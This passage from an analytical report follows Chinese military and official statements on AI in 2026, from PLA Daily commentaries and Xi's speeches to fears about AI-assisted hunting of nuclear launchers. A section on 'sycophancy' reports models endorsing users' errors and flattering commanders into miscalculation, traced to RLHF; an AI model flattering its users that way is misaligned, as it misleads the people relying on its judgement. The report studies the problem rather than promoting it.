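The ministry's English text is stricter than its Chinese text. In English, Jiang says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version lacks that clause and says only that people should lead (由人主导) the military use of AI. A commander could do that by setting an operation's aims and boundaries, then letting a swarm of drones choose its own targets within them. Xinhua's English report *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) opened with the stricter wording, so foreign readers saw a firmer promise. Ellis had found China tailoring its language to different audiences in earlier documents, but a single missing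 clause could also be an editor's choice. In May, *Global Times* printed a very similar sentence about weapon systems in Chinese, so the idea was not reserved for foreigners.

Jiang did not mention Oppenheimer, and the film he chose, *The Terminator*, suggests a different kind of restraint. In the film, humans lose control of the machine. Someone who fears that outcome can keep building AI weapons as long as they stay under human control. The atomic bomb worked as its makers intended, and Oppenheimer's committee later asked whether anyone should have a more powerful one. The committee's objections to the hydrogen bomb would have applied even if people could reliably control the weapon.

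The statement also puts the responsibility on governments. Jiang did not mention Anthropic's refusal, though he might have been expected to welcome the company's line against fully autonomous weapons. In foreign coverage, AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reported his warning alongside the blacklisting of Anthropic and the Pentagon's confirmation that it had cleared Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company, for classified use. In China's state-run English press, Yang's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026) also made the company's dispute its main subject. The experts Yang consulted feared an AI arms race and wanted the international community to agree quickly on clear red lines. Their call was more urgent than anything in the ministry's answer.

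One day before Jiang's statement, another military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, had announced that China would spend more on the same technology. He was speaking for the armed forces' delegation at the annual session of China's legislature. Guo Yuandan (2026) reported in *Global Times* that Zhang's priorities for the year's additional defence spending included "intelligentization" for the first time, alongside mechanization and informatization. Zhang Junshe, a military expert, told the newspaper that the PLA had largely completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization.

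The spending announcement had stronger backing than Jiang's warning. In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee had called for the PLA to "accelerate" the combined development of all three. Jiang's warning was an official remark by a spokesman, and no comparable Party decision supported its wording.

### PLA Daily's "turning point"

On 23 April PLA Daily published a commentary that cited the Iran war as a reason to adopt military AI quickly. Liu quotes it in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, a South China Morning Post report from the next day, as saying that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". PLA Daily wrote that a military had for the first time integrated AI into the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to choosing targets, planning and assessing the results. It called a rapid transformation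 of combat through AI "inevitable" and said the PLA needed it to gain the advantage in future wars.

The commentary recommended uses in nearly every part of military work, which Liu describes in some detail:

| Field | Recommended use |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify and track targets in real time, issue alerts and predict the enemy's intentions |
| Command | Simulate battles, write several plans and compare them numerically, share data between platforms, and respond to sudden threats within seconds |
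| Supply | Predict repairs and shortages, automate warehouses, and carry supplies over the dangerous "last mile" in uncrewed vehicles |
| Munitions | Home in on targets autonomously despite electronic interference |
| Uncrewed systems | Fly in formation, penetrate defences together, attack in swarms and work with crewed units |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Detect and block hacking, recognise signals, jam the enemy and resist jamming |
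| Public opinion | Screen for disinformation and stop false information from spreading |
| Countering the enemy's AI | Disrupt an opponent's "intelligent kill chains" |

Most of these uses would cause little argument at the Geneva talks. Predicting when a truck will need repair isn't lethal, and a program that blocks hackers is defensive. The homing munitions are harder to reconcile with China's 2022 condition that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can always suspend it, because an army preparing for heavy jamming will want weapons that keep going when their radio link fails.

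PLA Daily did include a safeguard, calling for teams of crewed and uncrewed systems to follow the principle of "human-in-the-loop", with "an optimised division of labour between humans and machines". In Liu's account, the principle appears only in connection with these teams. It is also fairly loose. If optimising means giving each task to whoever does it best, the human may stay in the loop but leave the checking of targets to a machine, since a machine can compare thousands of images while an operator looks at one.

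PLA Daily recommends countering an enemy's AI, which armies might do with decoys or false signals that lead a targeting program to the wrong place. If Chinese specialists can mislead American software, American specialists can presumably do the same to China's. A commander would then have good reason to doubt the early warnings and numerical comparisons that PLA Daily also recommends, particularly against the most capable opponent.

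The newspaper also overstated what eight weeks of war had proved when it wrote that the campaign had "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's potential and strategic value. The number of targets is evidence that American forces could work very quickly, but not that they chose the right targets or that hitting them achieved Washington's aims. Liu's account of the commentary does not mention the school in Minab.

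Liu names no author for the commentary and does not call it an editorial or a "commentator" article, so it is safest to give it no more weight than a signed article. But it was in line with the Party's call six months earlier to accelerate intelligentization, and Xi called for faster adoption in July.

### Meng Xiangqing at the Shangri-La Dialogue

Professor Meng Xiangqing of National Defense University led the PLA's delegation of experts and scholars to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. In a session there on 30 May, he made a stronger case for restraint than Jiang had. Guo Yuandan and Su Yaxuan (2026) reported his remarks for *Global Times*. Meng said that people must hold final decision-making power over weapon systems, and that China opposes "developing and using" (研发和使用) lethal intelligent weapons that people cannot control.

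Meng said that every major scientific invention had brought great progress and could also bring great disaster. He did not mention Oppenheimer or the atomic bomb, though this idea often comes up in discussions of both. He said recent wars had shown that the military use of AI was becoming more dangerous, and gave the example of using large models to support decisions. His concern therefore extended beyond autonomous weapons to the kind of help that PLA Daily had recommended to Chinese commanders five weeks earlier.

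Meng spoke as a delegation leader and an academic, so his words have less formal standing than a ministry statement. But he was clearly presenting an official line, since he used the phrase "the Chinese side" (中方) and repeated Jiang's warning about algorithms and *The Terminator* almost word for word. Jiang had said that giving algorithms power over life and death "may" lead to a loss of control, and Meng strengthened this slightly to "very likely".

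Meng's wording may go further than China's 2018 position, depending on how much one reads into the single word "developing". The ban China proposed in 2018 covered only use, whereas a state that follows Meng's wording could not design the weapons either. China had already moved part of the way in 2022, when it asked for "self-restraint" in research and development, but opposing development is stronger than asking for self-restraint.

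Meng's description of the weapons also differed from China's 2022 criteria. He mentioned only lethality and the absence of human control, and left out indiscriminate killing and self-learning. His description probably covers a loitering munition with no abort switch and no radio link, which the 2022 ban would not cover. If he meant it literally, China now opposes a much larger class of weapons than it did in Geneva.

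There are reasons to doubt that he did. Opposing a weapon in a speech commits the PLA to much less than proposing a rule against it would. Meng did not withdraw the five criteria, and he cited the position paper on military AI that China had submitted under the CCW. He said China supports a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", the condition its foreign ministry had set in 2025, but he did not say that the instrument should cover development.

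His phrase for the weapons, literally ones "not possessing human control capability", also leaves a large gap, because a designer can keep a weapon outside it by installing an abort switch that nobody in the field may have the time or information to use. The phrase would rule out a drone that cannot receive a command to stop but allow one that can, even when its operator is watching fifty others.

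A ban on development would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether it is autonomous. Meng warned of a "rule vacuum" in the military field but suggested no inspections or technical tests that might fill it.

### A warning about machines that agree

On 9 June, PLA Daily gave officers a more practical reason for caution in an article about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" as the military came to rely more on automated systems. According to PLA Daily, a model may endorse an obvious error because the user believes it.

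Chinese state television had explained the problem to civilians a day earlier with the case of a Mr Li from Hebei province, who lost 600 yuan after following a chatbot's advice on changing an air ticket. When he complained, he received a chatbot message promising compensation and requesting his payment code. No money arrived, so he used the chatbot to help write a lawsuit against it, and the Beijing Internet Court confirmed receiving his complaint.

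The cause is a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Tian Tian, who works on AI safety, told the broadcaster that people score partly on whether an answer is true and useful, and partly on whether it pleases them. The model therefore learns to please people. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that developers who depend on human feedback could reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it.

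Tian added that models rarely yield to the user's preference on questions with a clear answer, such as whether the sun or the moon is nearer to the Earth. They are more likely to do so when a question is ambiguous. This is a problem for an army because commanders mostly need help with ambiguous questions. A model will probably report a missile's range correctly whatever the commander hopes, but if he is convinced that the enemy will land on the northern beach and the evidence is mixed, it may produce arguments for his view.

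PLA Daily said a sycophantic system could distort assessments and ignore alternatives until it had confirmed a choice the commander had already made, leaving him in an "information cocoon". The newspaper was worried about command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where the PLA was quickly introducing generative AI. It expected more tactical and strategic miscalculations, leading to more losses and collateral damage.

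Human staff officers also flatter their commanders, but a commander who suspects this can ask another officer with a different background. Ten copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to share the same bias.

The warning casts doubt on the main safeguard in the other statements. Jiang, Meng and the April commentary all rely on a person to make or supervise the final decision, which helps only if that person can notice when the machine is wrong. A sycophantic model's mistakes match the commander's own beliefs, so he is the person least likely to notice them. Besides keeping control of the decision, he needs advisers who are free to disagree with him, or software that has been tested to see whether it contradicts its user.

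The same concern exists outside China. Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* introduces research by Jonathan Kwik on "bootlicking" military assistants, as the Dutch army develops its own chatbot, DefGPT, to help operators in wartime. Kwik recommends better design and better training for users. The experts on Chinese television similarly advised civilians to ask neutral questions, avoid suggesting an answer, and check the model's response against other sources before deciding. A headquarters could apply this advice by having a team that doesn't know the commander's view question the model, though that takes time, and PLA Daily had praised AI in April for responding within seconds.

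PLA Daily's argument for caution is about reliability, so engineers can partly answer it. If they build a model that disagrees when it should, the objection becomes an argument for using that model more. Fermi and Rabi objected to the hydrogen bomb because they thought it was evil, and making it more reliable would not have changed their minds. But a commander has a selfish reason to accept the reliability argument, since flattering software could lose him a battle.

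PLA Daily developed the argument further in November with *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, an article on uncertainty in intelligentized command. Its summary argues that technology has embedded uncertainty, less visibly, in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, a December article on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, adds that people make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility, while algorithms offer speed and pattern recognition. That responsibility would stay with a person even if the program were perfectly accurate.

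### Do the messages conflict?

On their own, the Chinese military's statements of 11 March and 23 April seem to contradict each other. In the first, its spokesman, Jiang, described the American use of AI as a step towards disaster. Six weeks later, PLA Daily presented the same war as proof of what AI could do. One explanation is that China recommends caution to foreigners while telling its own officers to hurry. Jiang's statement came out in English as well as Chinese, and Meng was speaking to an international audience, whereas PLA Daily is written mainly for the armed forces.

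The other texts from these months do not fit that explanation well. The article on sycophancy warned PLA officers, in their own newspaper, about software they were starting to use. Zhang Xiaogang publicly announced the spending on intelligentization the day before Jiang spoke, and *Global Times* treated it as good news. Caution and enthusiasm both appeared at home and abroad, so any attempt to hide one message from either audience was ineffective.

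The statements make more sense as a single instruction to adopt AI but keep people in command. Jiang opposed unrestricted use, which leaves room for extensive restricted use. PLA Daily's April commentary included a human in the loop, and its June article called for action to correct a fault in AI systems the PLA would keep using. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, combined the two ideas in a speech at the United Nations on 15 June. According to Fudan University (2026), he called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend" and said that China gives priority to preventing risks and governing security. Shen is a diplomat and does not speak for the PLA, but his speech shows that officials saw no need to choose between adopting AI and controlling its risks.

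This policy is consistent, but it leaves little room for an Oppenheimer moment, because if the trend is irreversible, governments can only make it safer.

The consistency also depends on keeping the principle vague. The American campaign is a good test because Maven is a decision-support system and people formally decide what to strike. If formal approval is enough to keep people in command, the Pentagon met the Chinese standard in Iran, and Jiang had little reason to bring up *The Terminator*. Jiang applied a stricter standard to the United States, under which software can influence a decision too much even when an officer signs the order. By that standard, the PLA would also need more than formal approval when using the planning and targeting tools that its newspaper wants, and none of the four statements explains what else it would do.

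In September the Chinese portal China.com relayed a Bloomberg report that American forces had used AI in deciding to attack the school in Minab. The report came too late to influence the statements made between March and June. The use of AI does not prove that AI caused the error, but if a person approved the strike, human command did not protect the people in the school.

The same thing could happen to a Chinese commander who obeys all four statements. Suppose an early-warning program marks a vehicle as a missile launcher. The commander already expects a launcher in that area, and the planning software's assessment matches his and recommends an immediate strike. He approves it with seconds to spare, and heavy jamming then prevents anyone from recalling the munition. The vehicle could still be a fuel truck, even though a person made the final decision, the weapon had an abort switch and no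 algorithm held formal power over life and death.

To prevent this, the PLA would need rules on matters such as how much time an officer must get to check a target, how many weapons one operator may supervise and what a munition should do when it loses contact. Such rules would slow its forces down in some situations, and speed is one of the April commentary's main reasons for adopting AI. The two messages are consistent about who should decide but conflict over how much time that person gets.

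## July to December 2026: Xi's call for faster adoption and fears for the nuclear force

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control and urged all sides to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). On 30 July, he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, that the PLA should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quotes that line from Xinhua, along with Xi's call to "gradually build an intelligent military system".

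The speeches are consistent. Xi was discussing AI in general with an international audience in Shanghai, and weapons and command systems with Party leaders in Beijing. But his sentence on unmanned technologies sets no condition about human control. He instead told the Politburo that combat capability was the ultimate objective of modernization and the criterion for judging it. That criterion favours human control only where such control helps the PLA win. An officer could take it as a reason to remove a human check that slows an attack. He could also take it as a reason to reject software that flatters its user or is easy to deceive, because such software loses battles.

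In 2022, Xi's report to the Party Congress called for "accelerating the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces" (quoted in Yuan, *China and AI-Military Integration*, 2026). By 2026 he was talking about applying the technology, which suggests he thinks the PLA has enough of it to use. The word "gradually" suggests he does not expect a complete system soon. His other deadlines are closer. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he wants the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary year, and to make "decisive progress" towards basic modernization.

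### Two articles in China Military Science

In August the latest issue of *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading journal of theory, carried two articles on using AI to speed up command. Few outsiders can now read the journal, so most of what they know about the articles comes from Bloomberg's report, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA republished on 26 August. Both articles may have gone to press before Xi spoke to the Politburo. If so, senior military academics already shared his priority and were not responding to his speech.

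One article is by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, which specializes in communications technology and the command of ground forces. He wants the PLA to collect enormous amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as the fighting developed. Zhu expects the main contest to shift from physical combat to what each side perceives and believes. He wants people and machines to work together to stay ahead of the enemy in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

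Automating decisions goes further than PLA Daily's usual formula, in which machines draft options and a commander chooses. How much further depends on which decisions Zhu means. They could be as uncontroversial as rerouting radio traffic when a relay fails, or they could include assigning missiles to targets, the kind of automation that Jiang Bin, the defence ministry spokesman, had warned about in March. Zhu's words reached InternetUA's readers through English and then Ukrainian, so the exact verb can't show which kind Zhu meant.

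The other article, by authors from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, is closer to the official line. It recommends that commanders use algorithms and big data to help them process information and develop their own plans.

Zhu also argues that technological self-reliance could let China turn fairly small investments into large strategic advantages, and he names hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems as areas in which to seek breakthroughs. A general who sees unmanned weapons as a bargain has little interest in an early limit on them. China is still some way from self-reliance, though. Bloomberg found that at least seven university laboratories supporting the armed forces had tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia.

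### Lim's argument about commanders

PLA Daily has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders. In August Jaehwan Lim argued that Xi had made this promise harder to keep by removing so many of them. On 24 January the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Lim described them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin was left, and he had made his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops in the field.

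Lim measured how often the promise appeared in PLA Daily. The full collection holds more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, and Lim searched the about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that gave a human commander the final say over AI-assisted operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI of any kind rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing the promise rose from roughly 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

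A keyword count measures how often a newspaper uses certain phrases, as Lim acknowledges, and it may include articles that merely describe an American policy in the same terms. Lim makes no claim about what officers privately believe. But the figures do show that the institution kept authorizing the message while its enthusiasm for AI grew.

Lim's explanation is that Xi does not fully trust his army's competence, so he removes commanders and hopes that machines might compensate for them. The purges and the turn to AI would then both be responses to the same problem.

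The timing counts against this. Xi told the Party Congress to accelerate intelligentization in 2017, more than eight years before the investigations of Zhang and Liu, and the United States has adopted AI for targeting without any comparable purge. Competition with Washington is enough to explain the Chinese programme. The purges also do not break PLA Daily's promise as worded, because it is about authority and responsibility, and a newly promoted general with no experience of war can bear formal responsibility for a strike just as Zhang could.

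The purges weaken human oversight because an inexperienced commander is less likely to recognize a bad recommendation. Lim is therefore more persuasive about the effect of the purges than about Xi's motive.

A later article in PLA Daily partly supports Lim. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized war"), published on 24 November, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng describe a division of labour in which machines handle quantitative measurement and people keep qualitative judgement, including strategy and the weighing of values. But they also write that the art of command will no longer be the sudden insight of a few military geniuses. Software would draw lessons from a database of past wars and exercises, making the art a shared resource that the system can keep improving. Such a system would be useful to the PLA, which is short of experienced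 generals.

Zhang and Meng also describe how software would choose what the commander sees. A modern battlefield produces too much data, so algorithms would rate each report for reliability, discard the noise and deliver a short, prioritized list. Suppose forty sensors suggest that a convoy is carrying missiles and one drone operator reports that it is carrying fuel. If the software discards the operator's report as noise, the commander still has final authority but would decide without knowing about the most important piece of evidence. Zhang and Meng present the filtering as a gain in quality and do not discuss this danger.

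They also expect soldiers, drones and lower headquarters to observe and judge without waiting for orders, so the force can keep working after an enemy destroys its command post. This would make the PLA harder to paralyse, but it leaves open who would approve an attack when the commander is dead or out of contact.

### Is technical change compulsory?

PLA Daily published several articles that autumn on whether armies have any choice about new technology. One of them, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization"), opens by quoting Engels on how technical advances force armies to change, then turns directly to AI. The website of *People's Daily* republished it on 24 October.

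The Engels passage is narrower than its use here suggests. Engels says that methods of fighting change once an advance is usable for war and armies have used it. He does not say that every usable technology must enter service. The passage therefore leaves room for a decision beforehand, when an Oppenheimer moment is supposed to occur, such as the one governments made about blinding lasers in 1995.

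For AI in general that time has passed, since American forces used it throughout their campaign against Iran. Engels's reasoning still leaves open which uses armies accept. A government could agree with him fully and still forbid machines to select human targets. The title of the October article draws attention away from that question, because an officer who wants to grasp a trend's momentum has already decided to go along with it.

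Engels's remark that such changes often go against commanders' wishes is also hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's promise. If technology changes warfare regardless of what commanders want, a commander may approve every strike and still have no say over how quickly he must decide or how many strikes he must approve in an hour.

Three weeks earlier, on 1 October, PLA Daily had given institutions more credit. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms") opens by arguing that a technical lead does not automatically become fighting power. It says muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through the way armies organized themselves, fought and commanded, not through technology alone. Campaigners in Vienna had used the bomb to ask whether anyone should build a weapon, while the October article uses it to explain how an army gets full value from a weapon it already has. The nuclear example is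 the weakest of the three, since the bomb had changed war by August 1945, before any army had reorganized around it.

The tone was more urgent by late November. In a 25 November article in the newspaper titled *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), Zhang Xicheng compared preparation for intelligentized war to an exam. He called it both a compulsory question and a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first, and wrote that failing to answer is the greatest risk. He argued that an army that falls even slightly behind will find it very hard to catch up, so the PLA has "no other choice" (别无选择) but to strive to be first.

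Zhang's argument depends on how much it matters to be first. Chinese analysts often say that AI lets a country that is behind "overtake on a curve", a motor racing phrase that Yuan found in their writing. If so, a country could delay briefly to agree on rules and still catch up. Zhang warns that the chance to overtake disappears for anyone who hesitates. He gives no example of an army that lost its chance this way, and China's own record is hard to reconcile with his warning. China tested its first atomic bomb nineteen years after the United States and still built a deterrent.

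Most of his article is about training and equipment. He complains that some units with new equipment still plan operations from old experience and use intelligent platforms as though they were fighting a mechanized war. Without shared data and trained people, he writes, even the most advanced machine is a "technological ornament". He wants officers who understand both algorithms and tactics, and he wants new methods tested against a real opponent in training before anyone trusts them. With "no other choice", he is therefore rebuking slow units more than taking a position on arms control. But the phrase leaves no room for restraint, and the article doesn't mention that the Chinese government has proposed banning some AI weapons.

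### How AI could threaten China's nuclear force

Chinese military writers have their own reason to fear other countries' AI. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an attack to strike back. It also has fewer warheads to lose. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed.

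Many Chinese missiles travel on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. To destroy one, an enemy must photograph the area, recognize the truck in the picture and hit it before it leaves. AI mainly speeds up the recognition. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and analysts take an hour to find it in a satellite picture, it could by then be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If software finds it in ten minutes, that area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Real launchers need usable roads, which makes the search easier, but they can also hide in tunnels.

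A modest improvement in finding launchers can greatly weaken deterrence. If an attacker destroys half of 100 launchers, 50 remain. If better software raises the attacker's success rate to 90 per cent, only 10 remain, and missile defences might stop most of the missiles they fire. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear this combination. They expect AI to help the United States find launchers on land and at sea, strike them with precise conventional or nuclear weapons, and track the surviving missiles more accurately for its defences.

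Drones add to the worry. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* discusses a July 2021 PLA Daily article, which argued that drone swarms could penetrate several layers of air defence and destroy missiles, command posts and warning systems before China could retaliate. The article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a variation on mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

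China's ballistic-missile submarines are another weak point. China has six, compared with America's fourteen, and a Chinese scholar cited by China Brief says they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages these submarines must use to reach the open ocean, then follow them. According to a study that Yuan quotes, China has itself already placed sensors in the sea and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines worldwide, though Chinese writers generally present the hunt for nuclear forces as an American threat.

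Some Chinese scholars doubt the danger. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI affects the form of war, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) conclude that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of major powers without affecting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. They expect it to help preserve a fragile balance between the great powers. China Brief reports more specific objections from a 2020 article in the same journal, apparently theirs. According to that article, a drone with a conventional warhead can't break open a reinforced silo, its range is shorter than a ballistic missile's, caves and mountains protect launchers from it, and the ocean is too large for any practical number of underwater drones to cover.

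These objections are strong against drones but weaker against AI in general. Satellites don't share drones' range limits, and a program that directs an ordinary missile to its target doesn't need a swarm. The sceptics were also writing in 2020, when AI was much worse at interpreting images than it is now. Their point about geography has held up better than their point about technology, because better software doesn't enable a sensor to see through a mountain.

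#### Command networks and warning systems

Nuclear missiles cannot be launched if the order to fire never arrives, and analysts at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that AI-assisted cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear systems very quickly. An AI agent can search a network for weak points without pausing, and malicious software can rewrite its own code to avoid detection. The victim may not immediately know who attacked it, and in a crisis it may feel pressure to fire while it still can. China Brief adds that Chinese writers worry that terrorists or a third country could use "smart intrusions" to provoke two nuclear powers.

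The danger grows when conventional and nuclear forces share a network, which Yuan describes as a source of escalation. If American software attacked a Chinese communications system to blind coastal missiles, and that system also carried nuclear orders, Beijing could mistake a limited attack for the start of a nuclear one.

AI could also help China defend itself. The US Defense Department believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles on warning, after it detects incoming missiles but before they explode. Chinese experts think AI could sort the data, separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time, and some would also let it suggest responses.

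Other Chinese experts doubt that such software would be reliable. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers would have to train a warning system largely on simulations. Even a small error rate would matter. If the sensors recorded 200,000 harmless events a year and the software mistook one in 100,000 for an attack, it would raise two false alarms a year, and in peacetime all its alarms would be false. An enemy could also show the system misleading evidence, or fake a video of a leader giving orders. If China launched because of a false warning, it would accidentally break its long-standing pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

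Losing a conventional war decided by AI could also lead a country to use nuclear weapons. Huang Zhong (2020), a scholar in Guangzhou, argues in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent weapons: a new driver of international power struggles") that a country leading in AI will be more willing to threaten others with strategic nuclear weapons. He expects a country that thinks it will lose to be tempted to use small tactical nuclear weapons to recover locally. He concludes that a new arms race in intelligent weapons is unavoidable.

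#### What The New York Times found

These fears had become common in Chinese research by November 2026. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the studies warn AI could help American forces detect, track and hit Chinese missiles faster. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes, the American analyst whose proposal about Chinese data centres had angered commentators in Shanghai, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

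Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could let the United States cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a forecast, and it does not show that Washington has such a system or wants one. Faster decisions would not shorten a missile's flight time, but they would matter most against moving targets. A launcher that stops for ten minutes would be gone before a president who needs 20 minutes could order a strike, but would still be there if the decision took 90 seconds.

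A president with 90 seconds to decide whether to use nuclear weapons would still satisfy the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which calls for human control over that decision. Chinese military researchers can see from the United States that such control may be worth very little.

More than 100 studies are good evidence of what specialists worry about but weaker evidence of how Xi weighs the danger, since researchers who study a threat have reasons to describe it as serious. China Brief points out that Beijing has been open about its general hopes for AI but very secretive about its nuclear plans, so published debate has limited value for predicting what Beijing will do.

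### Limits or more missiles?

This fear could lead China to seek an agreement that keeps AI away from nuclear targeting, or to build a force too large and too well hidden for AI to destroy. Most of the practical advice in Chinese writing is about building such a force.

China Brief cites a March 2025 article from Shanghai, probably the one by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, which predicts that American AI will raise the requirements for China's "strong strategic deterrent system". The article says China would respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Xi had called for a strategic deterrence system in nearly the same words at the 2022 Party Congress, so the scholars gave a new reason for an existing Party policy. Writers in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* recommended backup communications networks, stronger protection and a layout that is hard for an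 enemy to map. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, who argued in 2024 that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, advised China to watch American strategy closely and prepare its response.

China's forces are changing in the same direction. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and in July test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Stanciuc reports a widespread forecast that it will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and says it is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. AI cannot fully explain these changes, because Chinese experts were worried about precise conventional weapons before current AI systems existed. But silos make sense as a response to AI. Foreign analysts have already found them, so better searching helps an attacker little, and drones that might catch a missile truck cannot break through a silo's concrete.

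Building more launchers is an expensive response if attackers keep getting better at finding them. In the earlier example, an attacker who can destroy 90 per cent of the launchers leaves 10 out of 100. To have 50 survivors again, the defender would need 500. American planners would see the 500 launchers without knowing the reasoning behind them, and would probably build more of their own.

The arithmetic ought to make limits attractive, and there are some signs that it does. Ding and Jiang have proposed rules for AI in nuclear systems, and Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a research centre under the foreign ministry, warned in April 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation. But a limit that dealt with China's main fear would have to restrict how the United States searches satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers. American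 forces use the same satellites and software against ships and aircraft, and no inspector could tell from the code which search an analyst will run next. China therefore could not verify such a limit in the way it can verify that a silo exists.

Verification is also difficult because nobody can see how the other side's AI reaches its conclusions. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts consider this "black box" dangerous in a crisis, when each government must guess what the other's system will recommend. That is an argument for exchanging information about such systems, but it has so far led to fewer concrete recommendations than the argument for more survivable missiles.

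### Diplomacy in the second half of the year

At Tsinghua University on June 30, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds in military AI. Scientists would define the thresholds, and he wanted the United States and China to discuss the idea. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, does not report him mentioning Oppenheimer, but a pause designed by scientists is closer to what people hoped for in the 1940s than anything in the Chinese texts from these months.

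Geiss conceded that a global convention was unrealistic for now. He thought countries broadly agreed on some principles, including keeping AI entirely out of nuclear command and control. Chinese experts have not agreed on that principle. Several of them want AI to sort early-warning data and offer leaders options, which would put it inside the command system even if a person gave the final order. Negotiators of a moratorium would have to decide whether it covers software that identifies probable missiles.

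Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel who spoke at the same event, wanted China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, to lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe. China usually complains that leading countries write rules to preserve their lead, but Zhou accepted that China is now a leading country and had no objection to its acting as one. Smaller states might make the same complaint about both countries. As a retired officer, Zhou was speaking for himself, and his proposal differs from the official preference for working through the United Nations, where smaller states have a voice.

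Washington and Beijing could agree on limits for nuclear early-warning software without waiting for consensus among more than a hundred governments. Scholars continued to work on a two-country approach, and in September Brookings published American and Chinese perspectives on steps the two countries could take. Presidents Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen on 19 November for what a caption in Stanciuc's article calls a China–Russia–US summit. Russia has almost three times as many deployed warheads as China has in total, so a limit on using AI to hunt missiles would benefit Beijing more if Moscow joined it. Including Russia would also give each government two other programmes to verify.

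## What the commentary reveals about Chinese military intentions

In June 2026, PLA Daily warned officers about software that flatters its users. Less than six months later, it told them they had "no other choice" but to be first. Selective quotation can therefore make the PLA look either frightened of AI or reckless with it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by reading Chinese military writing in bulk.

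*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, covers all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 130 Chinese journal articles, concentrating on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal articles and news pieces.

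| Study | Period | Selection of texts | Findings on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | 2023 | Every theory article in PLA Daily, 132 of which discuss military AI | "Many" articles warn of lost control, accidental first strikes or escalation |
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | Journal articles that pair AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability" | Most authors think the technology could damage strategic stability |
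| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 journals where PLA authors often publish, plus searches of military and state news | Little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation |

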